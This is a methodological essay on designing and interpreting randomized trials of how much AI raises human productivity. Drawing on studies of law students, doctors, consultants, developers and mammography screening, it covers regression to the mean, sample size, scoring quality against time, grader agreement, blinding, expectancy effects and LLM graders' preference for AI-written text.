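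*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) shows why a trial needs a control arm. Students studied a technical subject on their own for three days, some with ChatGPT and some without. Among those without ChatGPT, the students with the lowest starting scores improved most. Some of that improvement was real learning, since they had the most left to learn, but if the study had included only a ChatGPT arm, researchers would have credited all of it to the AI.

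Noy and Zhang's writing trial has the necessary control arm, because half of the participants wrote both pieces without ChatGPT. Otis and colleagues averaged three surveys to measure entrepreneurs' earlier performance, and compared treated and control entrepreneurs within the higher- and lower-performing halves. Their result is also the opposite of what luck would produce.

The 2023 trial with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues provides weaker evidence on this point. Its often-quoted figures, a 43% improvement for the bottom half of consultants and 17% for the top half, compare each half with its own scores on an earlier task. Luck on that task would push the first figure up and the second down. AI may still have helped the weaker consultants more, but the gap was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

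The Alibaba figures are hard to accept as reported for the same reason. Ni and colleagues describe them as comparisons between treated and control agents in the same fifth. But the ratings of treated agents in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80 points, and the assistant's estimated effect on them is 0.81. If both figures are right, similar agents in the control arm did not improve at all, even though luck alone should have raised their ratings somewhat. The regression adjusts for each agent and each day, but neither adjustment removes each fifth's drift towards the average.

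The effects are also suspiciously large for a tool that suggests a couple of lines of text. Agents used the assistant in only some of their chats. Scaled up to every chat, the estimates imply that the assistant would raise the lowest fifth of agents from 2.2 points to 4.3 and lower the highest fifth from 4.0 to 2.5, making the worst agents far better than the best.

Luck probably doesn't account for the whole pattern. An average agent had about 37 rated chats in the month used for sorting, so that agent's average rating has an error of roughly 0.3 points. The error is larger for agents with fewer ratings. Ni and colleagues also found that top agents who had the assistant replied more slowly and had more customers come back within ten minutes, which fits their explanation that the assistant disrupted a routine that worked. However, agents tend to get high ratings in months when they reply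 promptly, so sorting by ratings also selects people who are likely to reply more slowly afterwards. Measuring how much the lowest and highest fifths of the control arm changed would settle the question.

### Did GPT-4 help weaker law students more?

Choi and colleagues avoided the simple error of looking only at students with AI when they concluded that GPT-4 had helped weaker students most. They asked how well a student's grade on an assignment done without GPT-4 predicted the same student's grade on another. If GPT-4 helps weak students more than strong ones, earlier grades should predict later ones less well when students use it on the later assignment.

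They expressed this as a slope. A slope of 0.5 means that students who did one grade point better on the first assignment did half a point better, on average, on the second. Because each group of students had GPT-4 for a different pair of assignments, the two slopes in each row come from different predictors:

| Grade to predict | Slope without GPT-4 | Predicted from | Slope with GPT-4 | Predicted from |
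|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.66 | Contract | 0.16 | Handbook, memo |
| Contract | 0.56 | Complaint | 0.19 | Handbook, memo |
| Handbook | 0.01 | Memo | 0.06 | Complaint, contract |
| Memo | 0.29 | Handbook | 0.25 | Complaint, contract |

The conclusion about weaker students rests on the first two rows, where the slope is much lower with GPT-4. But the predictor changes in those rows too. Choi and colleagues say that their method assumes every assignment predicts the others equally well, which seems doubtful given the table. Contracts and complaints predict each other well, but handbooks and memos barely do, with slopes of 0.01 and 0.29 even when the same students write both unaided. So GPT-4 may have had nothing to do with why handbooks and memos also predict the complaint and the contract poorly.

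With about thirty students in each group, all of these slopes are imprecise, so the conclusion could still be true. It would have been better to give every student the same unaided assignment first. The researchers also had first-semester grades for both groups and could have used them to sort all the students by a single measure.

### Ceilings and sample size

A ceiling effect can also make weak performers seem to gain more than strong ones. If AI improves everyone's work by ten points but the maximum score is 100, a person who would have scored 60 gets 70, while a person who would have scored 95 gets only 100. Harder assignments reduce this problem, as do measures without an upper limit, such as output per hour.

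Comparing uplift between groups also takes far more people than measuring average uplift. If the sample is split into two equal groups, each group's estimate is less precise than the overall one, and subtracting one from the other combines the uncertainty of both. The standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall uplift. Detecting a difference between the groups therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average uplift of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large.

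A simple two-arm trial needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average uplift of 0.4 standard deviations. It needs about 800 to detect a difference in uplift of 0.4 between the weaker and stronger halves of participants, and about 3,100 to detect a difference of 0.2. At $300 each, fees alone for 3,100 people would total $930,000. Choi and colleagues say they kept to about sixty students because a much larger sample would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

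Measuring each person more than once reduces the number of participants a trial needs. In a 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues estimated a gap of 0.27 standard deviations between the two halves of their sample. With one survey before and one after, and no adjustment for earlier performance, the standard error with 640 people would have been about 0.16, too large to be confident that the gap was real. Averaging several surveys and adjusting for earlier results made the estimate more precise.

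A small trial should report the average uplift and treat any difference between groups as a hypothesis for later work. Researchers should state in advance which split they care about. If they try ten unrelated splits that make no difference to uplift, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

### Doctors who did no better with GPT-4

The clearest early sign that skill with AI matters came from medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the reference sources. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

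Access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' scores on these cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30).

This doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better doctor, because someone had already examined the patient and written up the relevant facts, which is a large part of diagnosis. There are at least two possible explanations for the result. The doctors may have got worse answers from the model because they typed whatever occurred to them, whereas the researchers gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. Or the doctors may have got good answers and not believed them.

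An additional arm could separate these explanations by showing doctors the model's answer to the researchers' own prompt. If their scores rose to near the model's, the problem was in how they prompted the model; otherwise, it was in how they judged its answers.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested something close to this with 70 clinicians. The AI tool gave its own diagnosis, then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave it second, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than either group that used it. A good interface can apparently make up for much of what users don't know about prompting.

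Training may also help. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in using AI before a similar trial. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those without it. The gap was far larger than in the American trial, but the model and the doctors were also different. Doctors in both arms took the course, so we can't tell from this trial how much the training contributed.

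The trial with Pakistani judges assigned training at random, and the training greatly increased their use of the tool. But more use isn't always better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants a short introduction to prompting. On a problem chosen because the AI tended to get it wrong, 60% of the consultants with this introduction reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had only the AI and about 84% of those who had neither. Training for a trial should therefore spend as much time on checking the AI's answers as on getting them.

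### Screening, training, stratifying and measuring

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described four ways to deal with differences in skill with AI. Each has a different effect on what the trial measures:

| Remedy | Whose uplift the trial measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit only skilled users | People who are already good with AI | Says little about a whole workforce |
| Train everyone first | People with that amount of training | Costs time, and real users may get less |
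| Stratify the random draw by skill | Everyone recruited | Needs a measure of skill beforehand |
| Measure skill and adjust for it | Everyone recruited | Needs a large sample to compare skill groups |

A firm that wants to know what will happen if it buys a tool should recruit staff as they are and give them whatever training it would really provide. Screening for skilled users would make the tool look better than it will be in practice. Screening makes more sense when the trial is meant to find out what capable users could achieve.

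If researchers train participants, they should train both arms, as both Choi et al. and Qazi et al. did. A course on using AI for legal work also teaches some legal work, so if only the treatment arm took it, that arm might improve even without the AI.

Stratifying means dividing people into bands by skill and randomly assigning them within each band, so that both arms get the same mix. With only sixty people, a plain random draw can easily give one arm most of the experienced users. Stratifying takes almost no extra work once the researchers have a measure of skill, so a small trial has little reason to leave it out.

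Measuring skill well is harder. Anand and Idan report that their students' gains from ChatGPT depended on their skill with AI, and that neither grades nor prior knowledge made a detectable difference. The evidence for this is thin. The paper describes the measure of AI skill inconsistently, as students' own ratings in one place and as the researchers' inference from behaviour in another. The students were studying language models, so knowing the subject overlapped with knowing how to use a chatbot. With 179 students, the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect of grades.

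Anand and Idan also found a correlation of only 0.26 between skill with AI and a preference for studying with it. Asking people whether they like AI is a poor way to find out whether they use it well. A short practical test is better. Before participants are randomly assigned, each could spend fifteen minutes using the AI on a question that its first answer usually gets wrong, and graders could score whether the participant noticed and corrected the error. Chat logs from the trial can't replace this test, because the control arm has none.

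Giving people a better structure for their work may partly make up for a lack of skill. Anand and Idan gave some students with little prior knowledge a roadmap of topics to ask ChatGPT about. Those students scored 45% on the final exam, against 38% for similar students without a roadmap, and those with the least AI skill seemed to benefit most. Both results fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

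Designers who care about future users can also randomize the amount of practice. For example, one group could get an hour with the tool before the trial and another could get twenty hours, each with its own control arm. If uplift is much larger after twenty hours, a trial with beginners will understate how much the same model can help people once they are used to it.

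## Measuring quality and speed together

Equally skilled people can use the same help in different ways. Suppose an AI system saves three lawyers an hour each on a memo. The first stops an hour early, the second spends the hour strengthening her argument, and the third researches a side issue she would normally have left out. If a trial measured only time, the results would show a gain only for the first lawyer. If it measured only quality, they would leave out the first lawyer's gain, and would include the third lawyer's extra research only if the graders could give points for it.

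A trial's instructions can influence whether participants use the time AI saves to finish sooner or to improve their work. Choi and colleagues told law students to imagine a client worried about the bill, and GPT-4 saved them time with little change in their grades. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, told doctors to put the quality of their answers ahead of finishing every case, and doctors with GPT-4 took longer and scored higher than those without it. The people and tasks also differed, so the instructions may only partly explain why the results diverged. Still, telling participants what to prioritize partly determines which outcome improves.

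### Four designs

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | How much better the work is after the same number of minutes | People who would have stopped early have to keep going |
| Fixed quality | How long people take to reach a set standard | Needs a reliable test of the standard, and some people never pass it |
| Both free | How people choose to use the help | Time and quality can move in opposite directions |
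| Combined score | Quality and time as a single number | The formula decides how much quality a minute is worth |

A fixed time limit suits work with a hard deadline. In METR's pilot, everyone had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Because METR could also compare results at earlier points, it could report how much sooner people with the newer model reached a given result. Researchers can do this for any task with a score they can track as people work.

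Holding quality fixed works best when it is easy to check whether the work meets the standard. In the early Copilot trial, developers were done when their web server passed a set of tests. But anything the tests leave out, such as how easily another programmer could read the code, can get worse without anyone noticing.

Trials that let both quality and speed vary usually still set a time limit, which can hide some or all of the time AI saves. Suppose a review takes 12 minutes without AI and eight with it, a saving of a third. With a ten-minute limit, the unaided reviewers stop at ten minutes and the saving appears to be 20%. With an eight-minute limit, the saving disappears, but the unaided reviewers leave more unchecked, so some of the benefit should appear as better quality in the aided reviews. Worledge and colleagues raise this problem about their own court trial, where they based the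 ten-minute limit on averages from a pilot.

### Quality points per minute

Schwarcz and colleagues used a combined score in their trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview, dividing quality points by minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that work done without AI scores 6.0 out of 7 and takes 60 minutes, while work done with AI scores 5.7 and takes 40:

*without AI: 6.0 / 60 = 0.1000 points per minute*

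*with AI: 5.7 / 40 = 0.1425 points per minute*

Suppose a draft written without AI scores 6.0 for quality and takes 60 minutes, while a draft written with AI scores 5.7 and takes 40 minutes. The ratio of quality to time rises by 42.5%, from 0.100 to 0.1425 points per minute, even though the AI draft is worse. If someone then needs 25 minutes to bring the AI draft up to 6.0, the total is 65 minutes, five more than the unaided draft took. The ratio falls to 0.092, 8% below the figure without AI.

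Bad work can also score well on the ratio if it is done fast enough. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so even the worst possible memo gets 1 point. Someone who hands in that memo after five minutes scores 0.2 points per minute, twice as much as the careful lawyer who took an hour. Percentage gains also depend on where the scale starts. An improvement from 3 to 4 is a gain of 33%, but on a scale from 0 to 6 the same improvement would be from 2 to 3, a gain of 50%.

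How researchers average the ratio of quality to time also matters. According to LawNext, o1-preview's largest gain in quality on any assignment was 28%, and its largest cut in time was also 28%. Even if both happened on the same assignment, dividing average quality by average time would give a productivity gain of 78% (1.28 / 0.72 = 1.78). But the working paper's largest productivity gain for o1-preview was 140%, probably because the team averaged the students' individual ratios, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who finishes very quickly.

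Suppose two students each score 5 points in 100 minutes without AI. With AI, one scores 5 in 40 minutes and the other still takes 100. Their average time falls from 100 minutes to 70, so together they produce 43% more points per minute of work. But the average of their individual points-per-minute rates rises by 75%. A firm that wants to know how much more work its staff will get through needs the 43% figure.

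It is better to report quality and time separately, so that readers can decide how much quality they would give up to save an hour.

One measure is the share of work that meets an acceptable standard, which researchers should set before they see any results. An average score of 5.7 could mean that every memo scored 5.7, or that 80% scored 6.5 and 20% scored 2.5. If partners accept anything above 5, the firm could send out every memo in the first case but would have to redo a fifth of them in the second.

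Researchers should also measure the total time until the work is acceptable, including review and repair. They should do this in both arms, because unaided drafts need correcting too. They should record whose time it is, since 20 minutes of an associate's time at $300 an hour costs $100, while 25 minutes of a partner's time at $900 an hour costs $375.

### Doctors who took longer and scored higher

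The trial by Goh and colleagues tested management reasoning, which means deciding what to do for a patient, such as which tests to order, what to prescribe and when to wait. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 American doctors had an hour to work through up to five written cases. As in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The doctors received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers after learning more.

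Several treatment plans can be reasonable, so the team needed a rubric listing what a good answer contains and how many points each part earns. For each case, a researcher, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field agreed on a rubric over several rounds. They awarded points for every answer they considered reasonable, up to a maximum for each question. The team then revised the rubrics after trying them on two pilot groups. One case concerned a 72-year-old who developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. Its rubric had 23 points, covering the first tests, the decision about blood thinners and the follow-up. A strong sample answer earned 21 points and a weak one earned 8.

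Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% of the available points, compared with 35.7% for those without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case (95% confidence interval 17 to 221 seconds). GPT-4 on its own scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

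A combined score would have hidden most of this result. Points per minute rose by only 4% because the extra time nearly cancelled out the higher scores. Two more minutes on a difficult case might be worth it to a hospital for a better plan, but perhaps not to a crowded emergency department.

The doctors took longer with GPT-4, so it may have improved their reasoning or just made them slow down. Each additional minute on a case was associated with only 0.6 more points, and the gain with GPT-4 was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time. This suggests that slowing down was a small part of the effect, but the adjustment isn't conclusive because doctors chose how long to spend. Goh and colleagues suggest adding a group that works without AI but is prompted to pause and reconsider.

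The rubric may also have favoured long answers, because it gave points for good suggestions and deducted none for bad ones. A doctor who listed more options had more chances to score, and a language model makes it easy to list options. Adjusting for answer length cut the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7. This adjustment may remove too much of the gain, because a doctor who adds an important test after using GPT-4 also writes a longer answer. Designers can reduce the problem in advance by limiting answer length and deducting points for harmful or irrelevant suggestions.

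### Whether graders agree

A rubric is useful only if different graders apply it the same way. In the management trial, three graders practised on the pilot answers and settled their differences. Two of the three then scored each case independently, without knowing whether the doctor had used GPT-4. If their scores differed by more than 10%, they met to discuss the case.

The percentage of cases on which graders agree can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

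*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Worledge and colleagues asked trained annotators whether each company's court papers supported the size of the debt it claimed. Two annotators agreed on 92% of cases, but kappa was only 0.50. Most papers were in order, so annotators who nearly always answered "satisfied" would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance. The team added a third annotator for every case and used the majority answer.

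Goh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 across all five cases, which is good, but only 0.58 on one of them. A low kappa on a single task often means that its rubric is vague, and a pilot can reveal this while there is still time to rewrite the rubric. High agreement doesn't prove that a rubric measures the right thing, since graders can agree perfectly while rewarding length.

### Serious errors that an average hides

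In the Los Angeles court trial, 32 of the 204 reviews in each arm involved a defect in the date of the last payment. A reviewer who approved every file without reading it would have been right 84% of the time on that question, while the unaided students were right 78% of the time. That reviewer would have been more accurate than the unaided students on all seven legal requirements, but would have caught no defects.

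Average accuracy is a poor measure when the errors that matter are rare. Worledge and colleagues also counted errors separately by whether the defect meant the court should refuse the judgment, reduce it or ask for corrected papers. A trial of legal memos could similarly count invented citations separately from clumsy paragraphs.

Serious errors can become more common even as average quality improves. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, o1-preview produced the largest gains in quality and also the most hallucinations. In the management trial by Goh and colleagues, one reviewer rated every response for possible harm without knowing which doctors had used GPT-4. The reviewer judged 4.2% of responses with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those without it highly likely to cause harm, but 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively, moderately likely to do so. Severe potential harm was about equally common in both arms.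 This is mildly reassuring, though it depends on one person's judgment.

If one memo in a hundred contains a serious error, there is a 37% chance that a trial with 100 AI-assisted memos will include none. One solution is to plant traps, such as an overruled case among the sources or a drug allergy deep in a patient's notes, so that every participant has the chance to make the mistake. This measures how often people make the mistake when a trap is present, but not how often they would encounter one at work.

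### Unfinished tasks and parallel agents

Timing only the tasks that people finish can make a useful tool look nearly useless. Suppose each arm of a trial has ten tasks, with a one-hour limit on each. Without AI, people finish the six easy tasks in an average of 40 minutes and none of the four hard ones. With AI, they finish the easy tasks in an average of 25 minutes and the hard ones in 55, which averages 37 minutes across all ten. A comparison of finished tasks shows a saving of only three minutes, even though the AI saved an average of 15 minutes on each easy task and let people finish four hard tasks that nobody finished without it.

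The simplest remedy is to report the times together with the share of tasks finished. Researchers can also count each unfinished task as taking at least the full hour. The unaided average is then at least 48 minutes, and the saving is at least 11 minutes. If more than half the tasks in each arm are finished, the median time over all tasks is a fair comparison too, because it doesn't depend on how long the slowest tasks would have taken.

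Goh and colleagues included only completed cases in their main analysis. Out of a possible 230 cases in each arm, doctors with GPT-4 completed 178 and doctors without it completed 197. The case a doctor was working on when the hour ended was more likely than average to be slow. Leaving those cases out probably makes the recorded times too short, especially in the slower arm, so GPT-4 may have added more than two minutes.

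Developers who run several AI agents at once create a different problem, which METR encountered in its late-2025 trial. For example, a developer might start four agents at nine o'clock, switch between them, and by eleven finish four tasks that would each have taken 90 minutes by hand. She has done six hours' work in two, but when timed separately, each task took two hours, so the AI appears to have slowed her down.

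Randomizing days instead of tasks avoids this, because researchers can count all the acceptable work done in a day. They should also record how much of the day the person spent on the work and what the agents cost to run, since that cost can matter much more than the hours saved. Michels and colleagues describe a developer who ran about a hundred agents at once without stopping to read the code, and report that three developers running a similar number received a $1.3 million bill for 30 days.

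### From written cases to real patients

No patient's treatment depended on the answers in the management trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, treats such trials as indirect evidence that can reveal possible benefits and failures but can't establish that AI helps in actual surgical care. Graders using a rubric can also give credit only for what its writers thought to include.

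A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening measured outcomes in real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomized between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard screening arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University.

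The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that covers an earlier report of the same trial:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
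| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier analyses reported a 44% reduction in reading workload. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI arm were each read by only one radiologist. That averages 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, or 45% fewer, so the 44% probably refers to the number of readings, not the time spent on them.

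The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share would still have risen to 78%. Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have made them ill. That is less of a worry here because the improvement was in invasive cancers, not in those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue.

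Interval cancers are a better test of whether less reading led to more missed cancers. They were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval fell just below that limit. The trial is good evidence that Sweden could cut the reading by almost half without a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

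This is stronger evidence than a graded exercise because cancers missed by a hasty reader eventually appear, even if nobody thought to include such mistakes in a rubric. Interval cancers affect fewer than two women in a thousand, so the trial needed a huge sample and up to two years of follow-up. The results appeared in 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, and by then newer systems were available.

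Radiologists' work also includes further tests on women called back after a suspicious mammogram, and these tests take much longer than reading an image. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, radiologists' workload would rise from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. That would more than cancel out the time saved by replacing one of two readers with AI. The Swedish trial found no significant increase in false alarms, but a trial that counted only readings could not have ruled one out.

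### Costs that arrive later

Software teams may face the same problem when AI helps them write code faster than colleagues can review it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, while the organizations' overall software delivery stayed flat. Michels and colleagues cite data from another set of teams in which review time rose by 441%.

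Such figures are hard to interpret without a clear unit. If total review hours rose by 91% while pull requests rose by 98%, each request took about as long to review as before. If instead the time per request rose by 91%, total review hours nearly quadrupled. The teams also chose how much to use AI, so selection may explain part of the rise.

The evidence on defects is mixed. Farrag reports that a 2024 randomized trial by GitHub, which sells Copilot, found AI-assisted code 3.6% more readable and 2.9% more reliable. In Google's 2024 survey of software teams, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 3.4% better code quality but 7.2% less stable delivery. Both could be right, since code that looks good on its own can still cause problems when added to a large system. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability because it was not an experiment.

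A trial can count the hours spent reviewing and repairing each piece of work over a fixed period, such as 90 days, and add them to the total for the arm that produced it. One useful early sign is how much code people delete or rewrite within two weeks. The period should start when each piece of work is finished. If it instead ends on the same date for all work, AI-assisted work that is finished sooner will have more time for its bugs to come to light and will look worse than it is.

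## Blinding, expectations and control groups that use AI anyway

A grader deciding whether a rewritten passage fixes a mistake may judge it differently after learning that AI wrote the first version. Medical researchers guard against this with blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Drug trials can blind even the patients, because a sugar pill can look just like the drug, but a lawyer who works with a chatbot knows which arm of the trial she is in.

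Researchers who can't blind the participants can still blind other people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore asks them to report on each role separately:

| Role | Can they be blind? | What knowing could change |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Seldom | Effort and willingness to finish |
| Staff who answer questions | Partly | How much help and encouragement they give |
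| Graders | Usually, unless the writing gives the condition away | Scores |
| Analysts | Almost always | Which data they exclude and which analysis they prefer |

Analysts are the easiest people to blind. A colleague renames the arms "A" and "B", and the analysts decide what to exclude and how to calculate the results before learning which is which. The colleague has to withhold chat logs until then, because only one arm has them.

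Study staff are harder to blind. A researcher who is keen on AI may give the treatment arm a fuller introduction without noticing. Written scripts and standard answers reduce this risk. A separate help desk for the software also helps, because staff who answer questions about the assignments don't hear who is having trouble with the chatbot.

### How belief can change performance

Participants usually learn from the consent form that the study is about AI. Those given the AI may try harder because they expect to do well or guess that the researchers hope they will. They may also relax and leave the work to the AI. Those not given it may lose interest, as some of METR's developers did when they abandoned tasks, or work harder to prove that they don't need it. An expectancy effect is a change in performance caused by beliefs about the AI rather than by its help.

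Suppose an AI's help adds ten points to the score of a memo. If enthusiasm raises scores in the treatment arm by another two points, and disappointment lowers scores in the control arm by three, the measured uplift will be 15 points.

Paskov and colleagues describe two ways to treat the extra points. Researchers can try to remove expectations as a distortion, or accept them as part of how people really use AI. The choice depends on the question. A firm that buys the tool also gets its lawyers' enthusiasm, at least until the novelty wears off, so its estimate should include those two points. A laboratory that wants to know what the model itself contributes should leave them out. The three points of disappointment are hard to justify including in either estimate, because lawyers at a firm that never bought the tool haven't just lost a draw for it. That leaves an estimate of 12 points for the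 firm and ten for the laboratory.

### Experiments with AI that does nothing

Researchers in human-computer interaction have measured expectancy effects by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people scrambled words to solve. In the first experiment, they told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty, another that the system would respond to their errors, and a third that an AI would read their stress from a webcam. In the second, each person worked once with the webcam story and once without it.

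*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) used a faster task, in which people had to identify a letter shown for a twentieth of a second. Participants had electrodes attached to their hands and were told that an AI would use the readings to set the pace. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) had students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, which was described in some rounds as AI-assisted.

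| Experiment | People analysed | With sham AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, separate groups | 255 | 71.1% solved (errors), 67.6% (webcam) | 70.6% solved |
| Kosch and colleagues, same people in both conditions | 75 | 61.2% solved | 60.8% solved |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | 90.1% correct, 604 milliseconds | 89.4% correct, 611 milliseconds |
| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | No significant difference in speed or errors | – |

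The stories mostly succeeded in making people expect to do better. In the second word-puzzle experiment, participants predicted about three more correct answers out of 40 with the sham AI. Their scores hardly changed, but the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the sham AI tended to gain more with it (a correlation of 0.28). They take this as partial support for the idea that expectations affect performance. The support is weak because these differences in expectation weren't randomly assigned. The experiment did control the story people were told about the AI, and that story raised expectations without raising the average score.

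Kloft and colleagues detected an improvement in speed of only about 1%, and practice between the first and second halves of the session made three times as much difference. People who said afterwards that they had believed in the AI improved no more than the others. That is odd if belief caused the improvement, though people may have misremembered their beliefs once they knew about the trick.

If expectancy effects in uplift studies were this small, they could explain very little of the time that law students saved with AI. But these experiments' results may not apply to uplift studies. Trying harder doesn't help much with a letter that is visible for a twentieth of a second, but it could matter a lot in a five-hour memo. And none of the participants had to give up a tool they used every day, so we can learn almost nothing from the experiments about discouragement in a control arm.

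### Partial remedies and their costs

If everyone in a trial gets AI, researchers can label two models "System 1" and "System 2" without saying which is supposed to be better. This makes participants' expectations of the two models much more similar, but the trial then measures only the difference between the models. Participants may also recognize a model by its style or speed, or ask its name. Researchers can instruct the models not to identify themselves, and ask participants at the end which model they think they used.

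A deliberately weak model can serve as something like a placebo, especially alongside a third arm with no AI. Suppose the average scores are 60 with no AI, 66 with the weak model and 80 with the strong one. The six-point gain with the weak model combines the effect of believing that the AI helps with any real help it gave. If neither the belief nor the weak model lowered scores, and the belief had the same effect in both AI arms, the strong model's real help is worth between 14 and 20 points. The extra arm requires more participants, and the comparison fails if people notice that their model is bad and become discouraged.

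Neutral wording is easy to use but not very effective. Kloft and colleagues told an online sample of 90 people that an AI had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users, but participants still expected to do better with it. Those who had to pass a quiz on the description were less optimistic, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.1 for the rest. Since people remained optimistic after an outright warning, they probably would after a neutral description too.

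Researchers can also ask participants how well they expect to do, once before assignment and once just after it. The change shows how much the assignment raised or lowered their expectations. Researchers can't correct the uplift by subtracting this change, because the people who expect most from AI may also be the best at using it. The questions may also lead participants to guess what the study is testing.

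A sham AI is the closest match to a drug trial's placebo, but a sham chatbot is hard to build. One that gives empty answers isn't inert like a sugar pill, because reading them wastes people's time. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control arm a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI switched off. This rules out a better screen as the cause of any improvement, but participants still know they have no AI.

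A sham is more practical for AI that works in the background. If a tool sorts documents by relevance, the sham version could show them in their original order. Kosch and colleagues searched the computing literature and found only four studies that compared a working system with a sham one. A sham requires deception, so researchers need an ethics board's approval and have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

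### Can graders tell who used AI?

Graders never see the participant at work, but the writing may reveal which condition the participant was in. People vary widely in their ability to spot AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, 2025) hired people to judge non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles, but also about half of the human ones. Five who often used it for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

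The frequent users looked for words that models often use, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Having a model paraphrase the articles didn't fool them. However, one of the five missed nearly every article by o1-pro, a reasoning model that was new at the time, so a grader who is good at recognizing one model's writing may not recognize a newer model's.

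Most other research has found people much worse at distinguishing AI output from human work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, and in 17 of them the researchers doubted that people could beat chance. Readers of medical school applications, for instance, were right 56% of the time. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raised accuracy to only about 55% in a test with GPT-3, an early model. In the experiments in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), members of the public did slightly better than chance at distinguishing AI legal advice from a lawyer's.

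The review may understate what the best graders can do. Ramos calculated margins of error from the number of raters, which is reasonable for conclusions about people in general. But with so few raters, two who judged physical therapy applications and were right 97% and 99% of the time don't count as clearly better than chance. A trial may have only two graders, and its blinding depends on whether those two can tell the difference.

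Nearly all of these studies compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. Participants in an uplift study edit what the AI gives them, which should make it harder to recognize. But a grader who reads sixty answers to the same question may notice that thirty of them make the same points in the same order. Researchers should assume that graders who use AI every day can often tell which answers were written with its help.

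### AI graders prefer AI writing

Using a language model as the grader is cheaper, but it can introduce its own bias. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) describes experiments in which models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same item. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recomputed the results from 21,828 of these choices. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was judging. Human judges did so 36% of the time.

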